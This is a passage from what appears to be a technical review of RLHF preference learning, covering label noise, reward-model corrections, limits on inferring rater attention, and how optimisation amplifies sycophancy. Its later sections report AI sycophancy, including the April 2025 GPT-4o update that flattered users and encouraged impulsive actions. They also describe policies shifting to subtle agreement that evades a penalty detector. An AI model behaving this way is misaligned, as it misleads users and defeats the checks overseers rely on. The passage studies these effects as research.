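The size of the gap affects how strongly training favours one answer over the other. In the running example, a gap of 0.41 under strong optimisation (β = 5) gave a ratio of 88 to 12 between the two answers. Halving the gap gives 73 to 27. A developer could compensate by doubling β, but that would also double the effect of anything in the scores that had not shrunk, such as a preference for length.

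Gao, Alon and Metzler measured the effect on policies trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. They recorded the win rate, which is how often the trained policy's answers beat those of the policy it started from. Below 30% noise, each extra 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise, training still improved the policy slightly. Random errors therefore do limited damage at the noise levels most projects probably have, but much more as noise gets close to 50%.

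### When a reward model departs from its own labels

A reward model doesn't fit every label it is trained on. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared two public reward models from the OpenAssistant project, one from before and one from after training on HH-RLHF. Training raised agreement with the human labels from 57% to 74%. On the remaining 26% of pairs, the trained model scored the rejected answer higher, even though its training data included the rater's choice. On 8% of all pairs, the earlier model agreed with the rater and the trained model did not.

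To check whether the rater or the reward model was right, Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label each answer as helpful or harmless. It found no difference between the answers in 73% of pairs. In the remaining pairs, its labels agreed with the human label 86% of the time when the reward model had ranked the answers the same way as the rater both before and after training, and 34% of the time when the reward model had disagreed with the rater both times.

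Many of these disagreements may be successes of the reward model, although Revel and colleagues' term for them, "alignment resistance", suggests failure. If most raters prefer harmless answers and one rater clicks on a harmful one by mistake, a model that learns the general pattern will contradict the mistaken label. But when two language models agree with each other and disagree with a person, that doesn't prove the person was wrong, since both models could have picked up the same preference from similar training text.

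Other researchers have used such disagreements to repair datasets. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the 20% of comparisons with the weakest measured preference made the reward model worse, and that flipping labels identified as incorrect improved it. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on human labels, then flipped every label that differed from the model's prediction. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in a set of summary comparisons. Policies trained on the resulting labels improved more than those trained on the originals.

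Flipping the labels that conflict with the reward model's scores helps only when the reward model is right and the label is wrong. In the biased example, 60% of raters choose the agreeing answer, and the reward model learns to score it higher. Flipping would overwrite the labels from the 40% who chose the correction, so every label would then favour the worse answer.

### Correcting for random flips

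A developer can change the penalty used in training instead of changing the labels. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) presents such a correction for DPO. The same correction works for reward models, where it is easier to follow.

Let L(A) be the usual penalty when the label says that A won, −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), and L(B) the penalty when it says that B won. The correction has three steps:

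1. Estimate ε, the chance that any label is flipped.
2. For each comparison, calculate the penalty for the recorded label and the penalty for the opposite label.
3. If the record says that A won, replace L(A) with [(1 − ε)L(A) − εL(B)] / (1 − 2ε). If it says that B won, swap A and B.

At ε = 0.2, the corrected penalty for a recorded win by A is 1.33 L(A) − 0.33 L(B). If A is the true winner, the record names A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. The average weight of L(A) is then 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, and the average weight of L(B) is 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0. The average penalty therefore equals the penalty from the true label. In the opening example, the correction turns the recorded 68% back into 80%.

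Wrong labels make a reward model's estimates less precise. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that when a fraction ε of labels is flipped, reaching the same quality takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as with clean labels. That is 2.8 times as many at 20% flips and 25 times as many at 40%.

They tested the method by training a small model to write positive film reviews, with 40% of the labels flipped. A separate classifier scored how positive the reviews were, from 0 to 1. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88, while the corrected version scored 0.99, the same as training on clean labels. When they used a separate reward model and reinforcement learning instead, the correction raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94.

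### When the error rate is unknown or uneven

In the film-review test, the researchers knew the error rate because they had flipped the labels themselves. For real data, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several error rates and keeping the one that works best on held-out comparisons. On HH-RLHF, the best rate was 10%. But the same kinds of rater labelled the held-out comparisons, so a rate that reproduces their shared biases will also score well.

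Wang and colleagues think it is unrealistic to estimate the error rate precisely. They propose a different penalty and prove that training with it still reaches the right answer if the developer overestimates the rate. Their proof assumes that every comparison has one correct answer, which all raters would choose if they made no errors. When raters sincerely disagree, an overestimate makes the majority look larger than it is. If 80% of raters prefer A and none of them makes a mistake, assuming a 20% error rate turns the 80% into 100%.

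Both methods also assume that every comparison has the same chance of a wrong label. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, reject this as unrealistic and estimate a separate chance for each pair. Their estimate uses the length of the answers, how predictable the text is to the language model, and the gap between the model's implied rewards for the two answers. This can capture raters' higher error rate on long or confusing answers, and so allows for effort that varies between comparisons.

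Xu and colleagues' method can't easily capture a preference for one kind of answer. They deliberately chose features that stay the same when the two answers trade places, such as their average length and the size of the difference in length. The method can therefore learn that raters often go wrong when one answer is much longer, but the features don't show which one. Raters who always favour the longer answer are wrong only when it is worse, and the method can't always distinguish those cases from the ones where it is better. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes learning from errors that depend on the content as an open problem.

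A correction for random flips makes a systematic error worse. In the biased example, raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, although unbiased raters would choose it 35% of the time. A correction that assumes 20% random flips treats the 60% as a stronger preference weakened by noise and raises it to 67%. The reward gap in favour of the wrong answer grows from 0.4 to about 0.7. To recover the true 35%, the developer would have to set the error rate at about 84% for this kind of pair only, which requires knowing in advance where the raters were biased.

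## Why comparisons cannot show what raters failed to notice

A developer who knew where raters were biased could correct for it, but Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that this bias cannot be identified from the raters' choices alone. Raters who examined two answers fully and found them about equal can produce the same votes as raters who missed a large difference.

### Attention as a cost

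Xing starts from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather information only while it is worth its cost. A rater who compares two answers about a drug interaction gains something by picking the right one, but looking up the drugs takes effort. The rater in the theory maximises

expected value of the choice − κ · I

where I measures how much the choice depends on the evidence and κ is the cost of each unit of information. The solution resembles the Bradley-Terry formula, and Xing works with a simplified version:

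log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β · Δ

- Δ is the reflective difference, meaning how much better A is than B in the judgment the rater would reach after taking in everything relevant.
- β is attention. In the underlying theory it equals 1/κ, so a difference that is cheap to check has more influence on the choice. (It has nothing to do with the β that stands for optimisation pressure.)
- η is the default, which is the rater's leaning before weighing the evidence. It covers the order of the answers, their format and anything else that stands out. A habit of siding with the user without checking the claim would also belong here.

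Suppose A is better by 2 and there is no default. At β = 1, raters choose A 88% of the time. At β = 0.1, they choose it 55% of the time. Adding a default of 0.5 in favour of B would then make them choose B 57% of the time.

The random clicking in the previous section weakened every preference by the same rule. In Xing's model, raters' attention can vary from pair to pair, depending on how hard the difference is to see. Most of the results below follow from this variation.

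The model is a simplification. Rational inattention motivates the formula, but Xing derives it exactly only in a special case. The formula also assumes that β is never negative, so extra attention never makes a rater more likely to choose the worse answer. A skilfully argued falsehood could violate that assumption, because a rater who thinks about it for longer may become more convinced.

### Close answers and hidden differences

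A near-even vote can arise in two ways. Two poems may be almost equally good, with a reflective difference of 0.2 and full attention (β = 1). Or one of two medical answers may omit a dangerous interaction, with a reflective difference of 4, but so few raters notice that β is only 0.05. The log-odds are 0.2 in both cases, so raters choose the better option 55% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model learns the same small gap for both pairs.

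Xing calls the first kind of comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". The second matters more for safety because raters will rarely miss a serious flaw that is easy to see.

Hidden differences also undermine a common way of reducing the number of labels needed. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label is most informative about the reward gap when the vote is close to even, so a developer might send raters the pairs that the reward model is least sure about. But if the vote is even because raters don't notice the difference (β is zero), each label is a coin toss and contains no information about which answer is better.

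### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Uneven attention can do worse than shrink a gap. In Xing's main example, answers A, B and C to one prompt have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and raters have no defaults. Here ε is any small positive number, and the last column uses ε = 0.4.

| Comparison | True difference | Attention | Log-odds | Share choosing the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
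| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | 60% |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 60% |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 88% |

This could happen if A were a technical answer that takes effort to compare with any other answer, while B and C were plain answers and C contained an obvious mistake.

The majority is right about every pair. But if A scores ε above B, and B scores 5ε above C, then A should score 6ε above C, and the votes put that gap at only ε. No set of scores reproduces all three results, so the fitted reward model has to be a compromise. Fix C's score at 0 and call the other two r(A) and r(B). For small ε and equal numbers of comparisons, the best fit satisfies

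2r(A) − r(B) = 2ε

2r(B) − r(A) = 4ε

The solution is r(A) = (8/3)ε and r(B) = (10/3)ε, so B, the second-best answer, gets the highest score. The equations are approximate, but the exact fit at ε = 0.4 also ranks B above A, with scores of about 1.11 and 0.98. The reward model then predicts that raters prefer B to A 53% of the time, although 60% of them chose A.

B scores higher than A because raters could easily see that B was better than C. A's advantage over C was twice as large, but raters hardly noticed it. Best-of-N selection with these scores would return B whenever A and B were both in the pool.

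More labels would not help, since the calculation already uses the exact vote shares. But the learned ranking depends partly on how often the developer compares each pair of answers. For small ε, A returns to the top if the developer collects more than twice as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair.

### Testing for cycles

Xing gives an exact test for data of this kind. Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce the votes perfectly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. In the example, the total is ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, so no scores can reproduce the votes perfectly, even though the majorities are consistent, with A beating B, B beating C and A beating C.

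Passing the test is weak evidence that raters did well. Inattentive raters can pass if they are equally inattentive to every pair, because this shrinks all the gaps between scores by the same proportion. Raters with many kinds of bias can also pass. If they add a fixed bonus to answers that agree with the user, or to concise answers, the bonus becomes part of each answer's score and cancels out around the loop.

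Xing applied the test to Chatbot Arena, treating each chatbot as an item and each vote as a comparison. Of 57,477 votes on 64 chatbots, 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 chatbots remained after Xing dropped ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could account for it.

Chance alone produces some cycles, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model. The cyclic share averaged 2.5%, and only 0.8% of the simulations reached the observed figure. This is good evidence that a single score per chatbot does not fully describe the votes. It is also evidence that such scores describe the votes quite well, since they capture about 96% of the variation and chance would explain over half of the rest.

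The result held when Xing required 50 or 200 votes per pair, but weakened (p = 0.06) when ties counted as half a win for each side. Coding prompts had the largest cyclic share of any prompt type, at 8.1% against an expected 4.5%. Xing notes that coding answers are hard to evaluate, which would fit the attention account, but the coding result could easily be chance (p = 0.088). Mathematical prompts showed no excess, although an error in a proof can be as hard to spot as a bug.

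### Cycles without inattention

Pooling the votes of people who disagree can also produce cycles. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives a minimal example. One rater ranks three answers a, b, c, another ranks them b, c, a, and a third ranks them c, a, b. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. The log-odds are 0.69 for each pair and add up to 2.08 around the loop.

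Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace this observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century work on church elections. They add that cycles can also arise when people compare answers on several qualities at once, or when the noise in their judgments is correlated. Their experiments show that a single chooser can be inconsistent too. They asked seven language models to make the same choices repeatedly, and in nearly every case found inconsistencies that no single ranking with independent noise could explain. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better.

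All of these causes are plausible in Chatbot Arena, where thousands of people vote on answers to their own prompts. A chatbot that writes good code but poor poetry will beat different rivals on different prompts. Xing acknowledges that pooling across people and prompts could produce the cycles, and claims only that the data are consistent with limited attention.

Comparisons between two answers also cannot identify hidden groups of raters with different preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey, cites a proof that identifying these groups requires rankings of three or more answers, and presents this as a reason to model the mixture of raters explicitly.

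### Many explanations for one vote

Even without cycles, comparisons cannot separate the three terms in Xing's formula. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, so the log-odds are 0.41. Each row of this table fits that vote perfectly.

| Explanation | Default | Attention | Reflective difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better and raters see it | 0 | 1 | 0.41 |
| A is much better but raters barely see it | 0 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
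| A is worse but has surface appeal | 0.91 | 0.5 | −1 |

Xing proves that for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed votes exactly. So a larger reward model or more comparisons of the same kind cannot rule out any of these explanations.

If raters have no defaults, the majority always favours the better answer, so a developer can tell from the votes which of two answers is better, though not by how much. In the three-answer example, following each majority would recover the right ranking. But the evidence that raters respond to length, tone and agreement makes it unlikely that real defaults are zero, and most projects collect too few labels on each pair to establish a majority.

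### What low attention costs in labels

Suppose the developer somehow knows that there are no defaults and knows the level of attention. The only remaining question is whether A is better than B by δ or worse by δ. Xing shows that answering it with an error rate of at most α requires at least

n = 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

labels. For a difference of 1 and an error rate of 5%, the minimum is about 3 labels at β = 1, 13 at β = 0.5 and 324 at β = 0.1. Because the number grows with 1/(β²δ²), halving attention quadruples the labels needed. At zero attention, no number is enough.

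If raters work twice as fast but pay half as much attention to each pair, halving β, the developer gets twice as many labels with a quarter of the information in each, and so half as much information overall. Nobody has measured β for RLHF raters, so it is unknown whether working twice as fast would halve it.

### Older work on imperfect choosers

Researchers who infer people's goals from their behaviour met the same problem earlier. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a person who eats at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, taking a longer route to the café that avoids passing a donut shop. A standard method infers that the person prefers donuts. The paper's model, which allowed for temptation, gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. Of 50 people shown the same behaviour, 54% also inferred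 a preference for the café.

The method works only because Evans and colleagues specified in advance what form temptation takes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that without such an assumption, any behaviour is compatible with any goal, given a suitable account of how the person turns goals into actions. Favouring simple explanations doesn't help, because "she wants money and pursues it well" is about as simple as "she wants to lose money and always does the opposite of what would achieve that", and both predict the same behaviour.

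A rater who picks flattering answers may want flattery, or may want honesty and keep making mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that deciding between these explanations requires a normative assumption, meaning a prior view of what counts as a mistake. Xing's result is a narrower version of theirs, in which the default takes the place of the unknown irrationality.

Inferring a rater's goals from their choices is a different problem if the rater is still learning to choose well, as a new rater might be. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove that in some settings an observer can infer such a learner's goals, and that in others this cannot be guaranteed.

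Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest a way to distinguish between explanations for the same action. In their example, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want to win and think from the cards that she will, or she may want Bob to win and think from his confidence that he will. How she reached the decision would show which explanation is right.

### Response times

The easiest part of a rater's decision process to record is how long it takes. Psychologists usually model this with drift diffusion, in which evidence accumulates noisily until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the formulas:

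P(A preferred to B) = σ(2bv)

mean decision time = b · tanh(bv) / v

Here v is the difference in value, which sets how fast evidence accumulates, and b is the rater's caution, or how much evidence the rater wants before choosing. Choices alone reveal only the product bv, which is the same problem as before. Adding the mean decision time lets us separate v from b, as in these two cases (time is in the model's own units).

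| | Careful rater, close answers | Hasty rater, larger difference |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | 2 | 0.5 |
| Difference in value | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Share choosing A | 60% | 60% |
| Mean decision time | 3.9 | 0.25 |

The votes are identical, but the careful rater takes 16 times as long.

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) derives a similar result from the weaker assumption that people decide faster when the difference in value is larger. If people choose A more than half the time, and their choices of B are not much faster than their choices of A, then A has the higher value on average. Occasional strong preferences for B could give B the higher average even when people usually choose A, but they would show up as unusually quick choices of B.

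Controlled experiments support the idea. Xing reanalysed 31,854 trials in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Average response times fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds at the largest difference. The response time for a single choice contained a little information about the size of the difference, but the choice itself contained almost none. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues tested their method on choices between money now and more money later in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026). Using response times raised the similarity between their estimate of the group's average preferences and the target from about 0.994 to 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match.

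In the one test here on real comparisons of AI answers, response time was not a useful signal. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, trained reward models on a dataset from 227 crowdworkers, treating faster responses as a sign of stronger preference. They compared times only within the same rater and among answers of similar length. The raters had also been filling in justifications and other ratings, so the recorded times may mostly reflect that work rather than the choice itself. Agreement among the four raters of each pair worked better, raising the score on a standard benchmark by 3.0 points. But agreement is calculated from choices, so it cannot reveal a flaw that all four raters missed.

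Reading time is another obstacle, because it depends on the text as well as the decision. Raters also differ in caution. Echenique and colleagues assume that all raters are equally cautious, and show that when they aren't, the estimate of caution converges to that of the least cautious rater.

A deeper limit is that v reflects only the difference the rater perceives. A rater who searches for ten minutes and still misses the dangerous interaction will look the same as a careful rater comparing two equally good answers. Response times can therefore reveal haste, but not a flaw that the rater couldn't find, or one in a part of the model's work that the rater never saw.

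To look for what raters missed, a developer could have them judge the same pair under conditions that require different amounts of attention. If the default stays the same, Xing's formula implies that the change in log-odds equals the change in attention multiplied by the reflective difference, so more attention should shift votes towards the better answer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a flattering answer after one minute and 52% prefer it after ten. Most raters still prefer the flattering answer, but the shift implies that the other answer is better. The inference fails if extra time also weakens the default, because the vote would then move towards 50% even if the evidence had no effect. Xing leaves experiments on evaluation time, access to information and AI assistance to future work.

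## How optimisation amplifies agreement bias

In the untied comparisons from HH-RLHF, raters favour agreement only modestly, by 59% to 41%, but a policy trained on such choices can agree much more often than that. Shapira and colleagues worked out exactly when optimisation makes a policy more sycophantic.

### The effect of optimisation pressure

Consider a prompt in which the user makes a false claim. Each possible answer either agrees with the claim or corrects it, and the base policy agrees with probability p. Since ideal training reweights each answer by e^(βr), with β again the optimisation pressure, the new rate of agreement follows in three steps:

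1. Average e^(βr) over the base policy's agreeing answers, and call the result m₁.
2. Average it over the corrections, and call the result m₀.
3. The agreeing answers now have a total weight of p·m₁ and the corrections a total weight of (1 − p)·m₀, so the trained policy agrees with probability

p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

This is higher than p exactly when m₁ is higher than m₀. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that the change in any behaviour's frequency equals the behaviour's covariance with e^(βr) under the base policy, divided by the average of e^(βr). The covariance is positive if the behaviour is more common in answers with a high e^(βr).

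In the simplest case, every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correction. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gap means raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5β). The table shows the result for three base policies.

| Optimisation pressure | Base policy agrees 1% of the time | Base policy agrees 30% of the time | Base policy agrees 90% of the time |
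|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 1.6% | 41% | 94% |
| β = 2 | 2.7% | 54% | 96% |
| β = 4 | 6.9% | 76% | 99% |

The raters' preference is the same throughout, but agreement increases much more when the base policy is undecided. A policy that nearly always corrects the user produces few agreeing answers for training to reinforce. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification almost disappears when the base policy is confident in its own knowledge. Strong enough optimisation would still make such a policy agree often. At β = 10, the policy that started at 1% would agree 60% of the time.

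### From raters' choices to the reward gap

When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change in the rate of agreement is approximately

β · p(1 − p) · (mean reward of agreeing answers − mean reward of corrections)

If p = 0.3 and the gap between the two mean rewards is 0.5, setting β = 0.1 raises p by about one percentage point. Under weak optimisation, whether p rises or falls depends only on which mean reward is higher.

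The mean rewards in turn depend on the raters' choices. If the Bradley-Terry model fits those choices, the mean reward for agreeing answers minus the mean reward for corrections equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, taken over all pairs of one agreeing answer and one correction.

Raters can prefer agreement in most of these comparisons even when its mean reward is lower, because a few strong preferences for the correction weigh heavily in the average. Suppose that for 90% of the agreeing answers, raters choose agreement over a correction 60% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.41. The other 10% endorse something so dangerous that raters choose the correction 99% of the time, which gives log-odds of −4.60. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so weak optimisation makes the policy agree slightly less.

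In this example, stronger optimisation has the opposite effect. A very low reward can only push an answer's weight, e^(βr), towards zero, while the weight of the milder agreeing answers keeps growing with β. Agreement becomes more common than in the base policy once β passes about 0.1, and by β = 4 it has risen from 30% to 66%, almost all of it in the milder form. Raters who firmly reject dangerous agreement can therefore still produce a policy that agrees too much in less obvious ways.

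Rare answers with very high rewards can make agreement rise at first and then fall as optimisation increases. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the remaining 5% are excellent explanations that score 3. Agreement rises from 30% to 37% at β = 1, then falls to 13% at β = 2, where the excellent explanations make up most of the answers. A developer who tested only a lightly trained policy would wrongly expect a heavily trained one to show increased agreement too.

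Best-of-N selects the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead. If every agreeing answer outscores every correction, even by 0.01, the selected answer agrees whenever at least one of the N candidates does. If each candidate has a 30% chance of agreeing and N = 4, the selected answer agrees 76% of the time. In practice, the scores of agreeing answers and corrections overlap, so the increase is smaller.

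All of this assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect training. Shapira and colleagues do allow for a reward model that fits the raters imperfectly. If its predicted preferences are off by ε on average, and all true and predicted preferences lie between δ and 1 − δ, the gap in mean reward is at least

average log-odds − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

If preferences lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is two percentage points, the subtracted term is 0.22, so average log-odds of 0.41 would still guarantee a gap in favour of agreement. With a worse fit, the gap can favour correction instead. In the paper's constructed example, no set of scores can reproduce the votes on four answers. The average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the fitted rewards favour correction by 0.07.

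### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models, which were trained on human comparisons and ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. They instructed the same language model either to support the user's view or to put accuracy first, generated 64 answers of each kind, and measured the gap in mean reward. The gap favoured agreement on 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user suggested one.

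The two instructions may also have changed the tone of the answers, since an answer written to support the user may sound warmer or more assured. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Not every prompt contained a real misconception, as one asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue.

Their second experiment tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by which kind of answer had the higher mean score, then applied best-of-N to ordinary answers from a different language model. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. This match is partly expected, because the same reward model measured the gap and chose the answers. The result is still useful, because a gap measured on answers one model wrote to specification predicted the effect of selecting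 among another model's ordinary answers.

They also compared a public model before and after reinforcement learning, and the trained version agreed with users' mistakes more often. This is harder to connect to the measured gaps, which favoured correction on most prompts. Larger increases in agreement on the remaining prompts could explain it, as could different gaps in whatever reward model the developers used.

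### Sycophancy during the training of Claude 2

Sharma and colleagues had already studied optimisation in a commercial system. They applied best-of-N with the reward model used to train Claude 2, choosing among up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. They also measured sycophancy at successive points in Claude 2's own reinforcement learning. The tests covered three behaviours:

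- giving kinder feedback on an argument because the user likes it
- changing a factual answer to match the user's guess
- repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem, although the model could name the right poet when asked

The model gave more biased feedback under both reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling. It repeated the user's mistake more often during reinforcement learning but less often under best-of-N, which also made it less likely to adopt the user's guess.

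Mixed results are compatible with the theory, because a reward model can favour agreement in one situation and correction in another. But Sharma and colleagues did not measure the reward gaps, so their results don't test the theory. The opposite results for the poem mistakes show that the reward model is only part of the explanation. The two experiments started from different models, and reinforcement learning trained on its own mix of prompts. Training on one kind of prompt can change behaviour on another, whereas best-of-N selects an answer to each prompt separately.

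For comparison, the researchers made the reward model less sycophantic by adding a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Best-of-N with this version consistently produced less sycophancy than with the original, so the reward model could favour truthful answers more strongly than it did by default.

A harder test used the 266 misconceptions described earlier. A model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers to each, and different reward models selected the best. On the hardest misconceptions, an ideal selector that always favoured truthful answers returned a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, presumably because none of the 4,096 answers was truthful. The Claude 2 reward model returned a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, a truthful answer was available but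 the reward model selected a sycophantic one instead. Across all the misconceptions, the answers selected by the Claude 2 reward model were still more truthful than the sycophantic model's average.

Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues infer that earlier training also contributed. They argue that reinforcement learning should have removed the sycophancy if the reward model strongly discouraged it, but the sycophancy remained.

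### An agreement penalty

If a reward gap makes agreement more common, a developer can subtract something from the reward to close it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that works. For prompts containing a false claim, the corrected reward is

r − λA

where A is 1 if the answer agrees with the claim and 0 if it doesn't. The size of the penalty is

λ = (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀)

or zero if that is negative. When every agreeing answer scores 0.5 too high, λ is 0.5 and the trained policy agrees 30% of the time, as the base policy did. Among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the base policy, this one is the closest to the ordinary RLHF policy, as measured by KL divergence. It therefore keeps as much as possible of whatever else the training taught.

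The correction prevents an increase but doesn't remove existing sycophancy, so a base policy that agreed with false claims 90% of the time would still do so afterwards. The formula also gives a different λ for each prompt, which is impractical at scale. Shapira and colleagues therefore propose a single value for all prompts with false claims. This keeps the average rate of agreement steady, though the rate can still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

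To apply the penalty, the developer must be able to detect when an answer agrees with a claim and know which claims are false. Without that knowledge, the model would also be penalised for agreeing with users who are right. Agreement is also often implicit, as when an answer discusses only the evidence for a claim without endorsing it.

If a detector misses even an uncommon form of agreement, optimisation can make that form common. Suppose the base policy agrees openly 20% of the time and subtly 10% of the time, all agreeing answers score 0.5 too high, and the detector catches only open agreement. With a penalty of 0.5 for detected agreement and β = 4, open agreement falls to 12%, but subtle agreement rises to 45%. The policy then agrees 57% of the time, mostly in the form the detector misses. Lamparth and colleagues found a similar side effect with a length penalty, which made their model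 more confident.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but point to an earlier experiment with a similar one. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to identify sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activations. They scaled the probe's score so that it varied about three-quarters as much as the reward across answers to the same prompt, then subtracted it from the reward.

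The test used requests for feedback on 300 poems. In one version of each request the user claimed to like the poem, and in another to dislike it. GPT-4 judged how often the feedback in each version was more positive than feedback given when the user expressed no opinion. Sycophancy was the difference between these two rates. An open language model wrote up to 32 answers to each request. As the number of answers grew, selecting among them by the original reward increased sycophancy, while selecting by the corrected reward reduced it.

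This is good evidence that a penalty can work under light optimisation pressure, but best-of-32 sampling gives a policy little opportunity to find the probe's mistakes. Papadatos and Freedman acknowledge that probes can be brittle, and leave the effect on other aspects of performance to future work. Feedback on a poem has no correct answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the probe would also penalise justified agreement.

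### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed system came from an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

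OpenAI trained its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI noted that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. It believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

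Changing the weights on the reward signals can reverse the effect of training even if the raters' judgments stay the same. Suppose the primary signal scores agreement with false claims 0.5 below correction, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 above. With weights of 80% and 20%, the combined gap is 0.3 in favour of correction, and at β = 4 a policy's agreement rate falls from 30% to 11%. With weights of 40% and 60%, the gap is 0.1 in favour of agreement, and the rate rises from 30% to 39%. These numbers are invented because OpenAI published neither its weights nor its rewards.

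Before release, OpenAI's standard tests found no serious problem, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI released the model because of the users' positive response, and later said that this was the wrong decision.

The user trial could not have independently checked for this problem because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward signal. Its measures included thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will score well on both the trial and the reward signal.

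By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account on 2 May, it said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models earlier.

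The episode fits well with both the amplification theory and the conjecture that RLHF is riskier when people rate answers to their own prompts, but it is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and the update changed several things at once, including the handling of memory and newer data. OpenAI did not publish a comparison that removed only the thumbs signal.

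### Sycophancy from earlier training

Amplification starts from the base policy's existing behaviour, which other stages of training can make sycophantic. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. But the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of the tests on OpenAI's base models in 2023 and found little or no sycophancy.

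Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that such studies disagree partly because they measure different behaviours. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models, ranging from models trained only to predict text to finished assistants. The user either included a claim such as "I think the answer is B" in the prompt or objected after the model had answered.

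The researchers measured how far a claim in the prompt shifted the model's log-odds between its own answer and the suggested one. A professor's claim already shifted the pretrained models more than an unreliable stranger's did. The finished assistants kept the same order in 196 of 200 such comparisons, ten for each model family and dataset. But much of the shift may have little to do with deference, since merely mentioning that B was one of the options shifted the log-odds at least half as much as a professor saying that B was correct.

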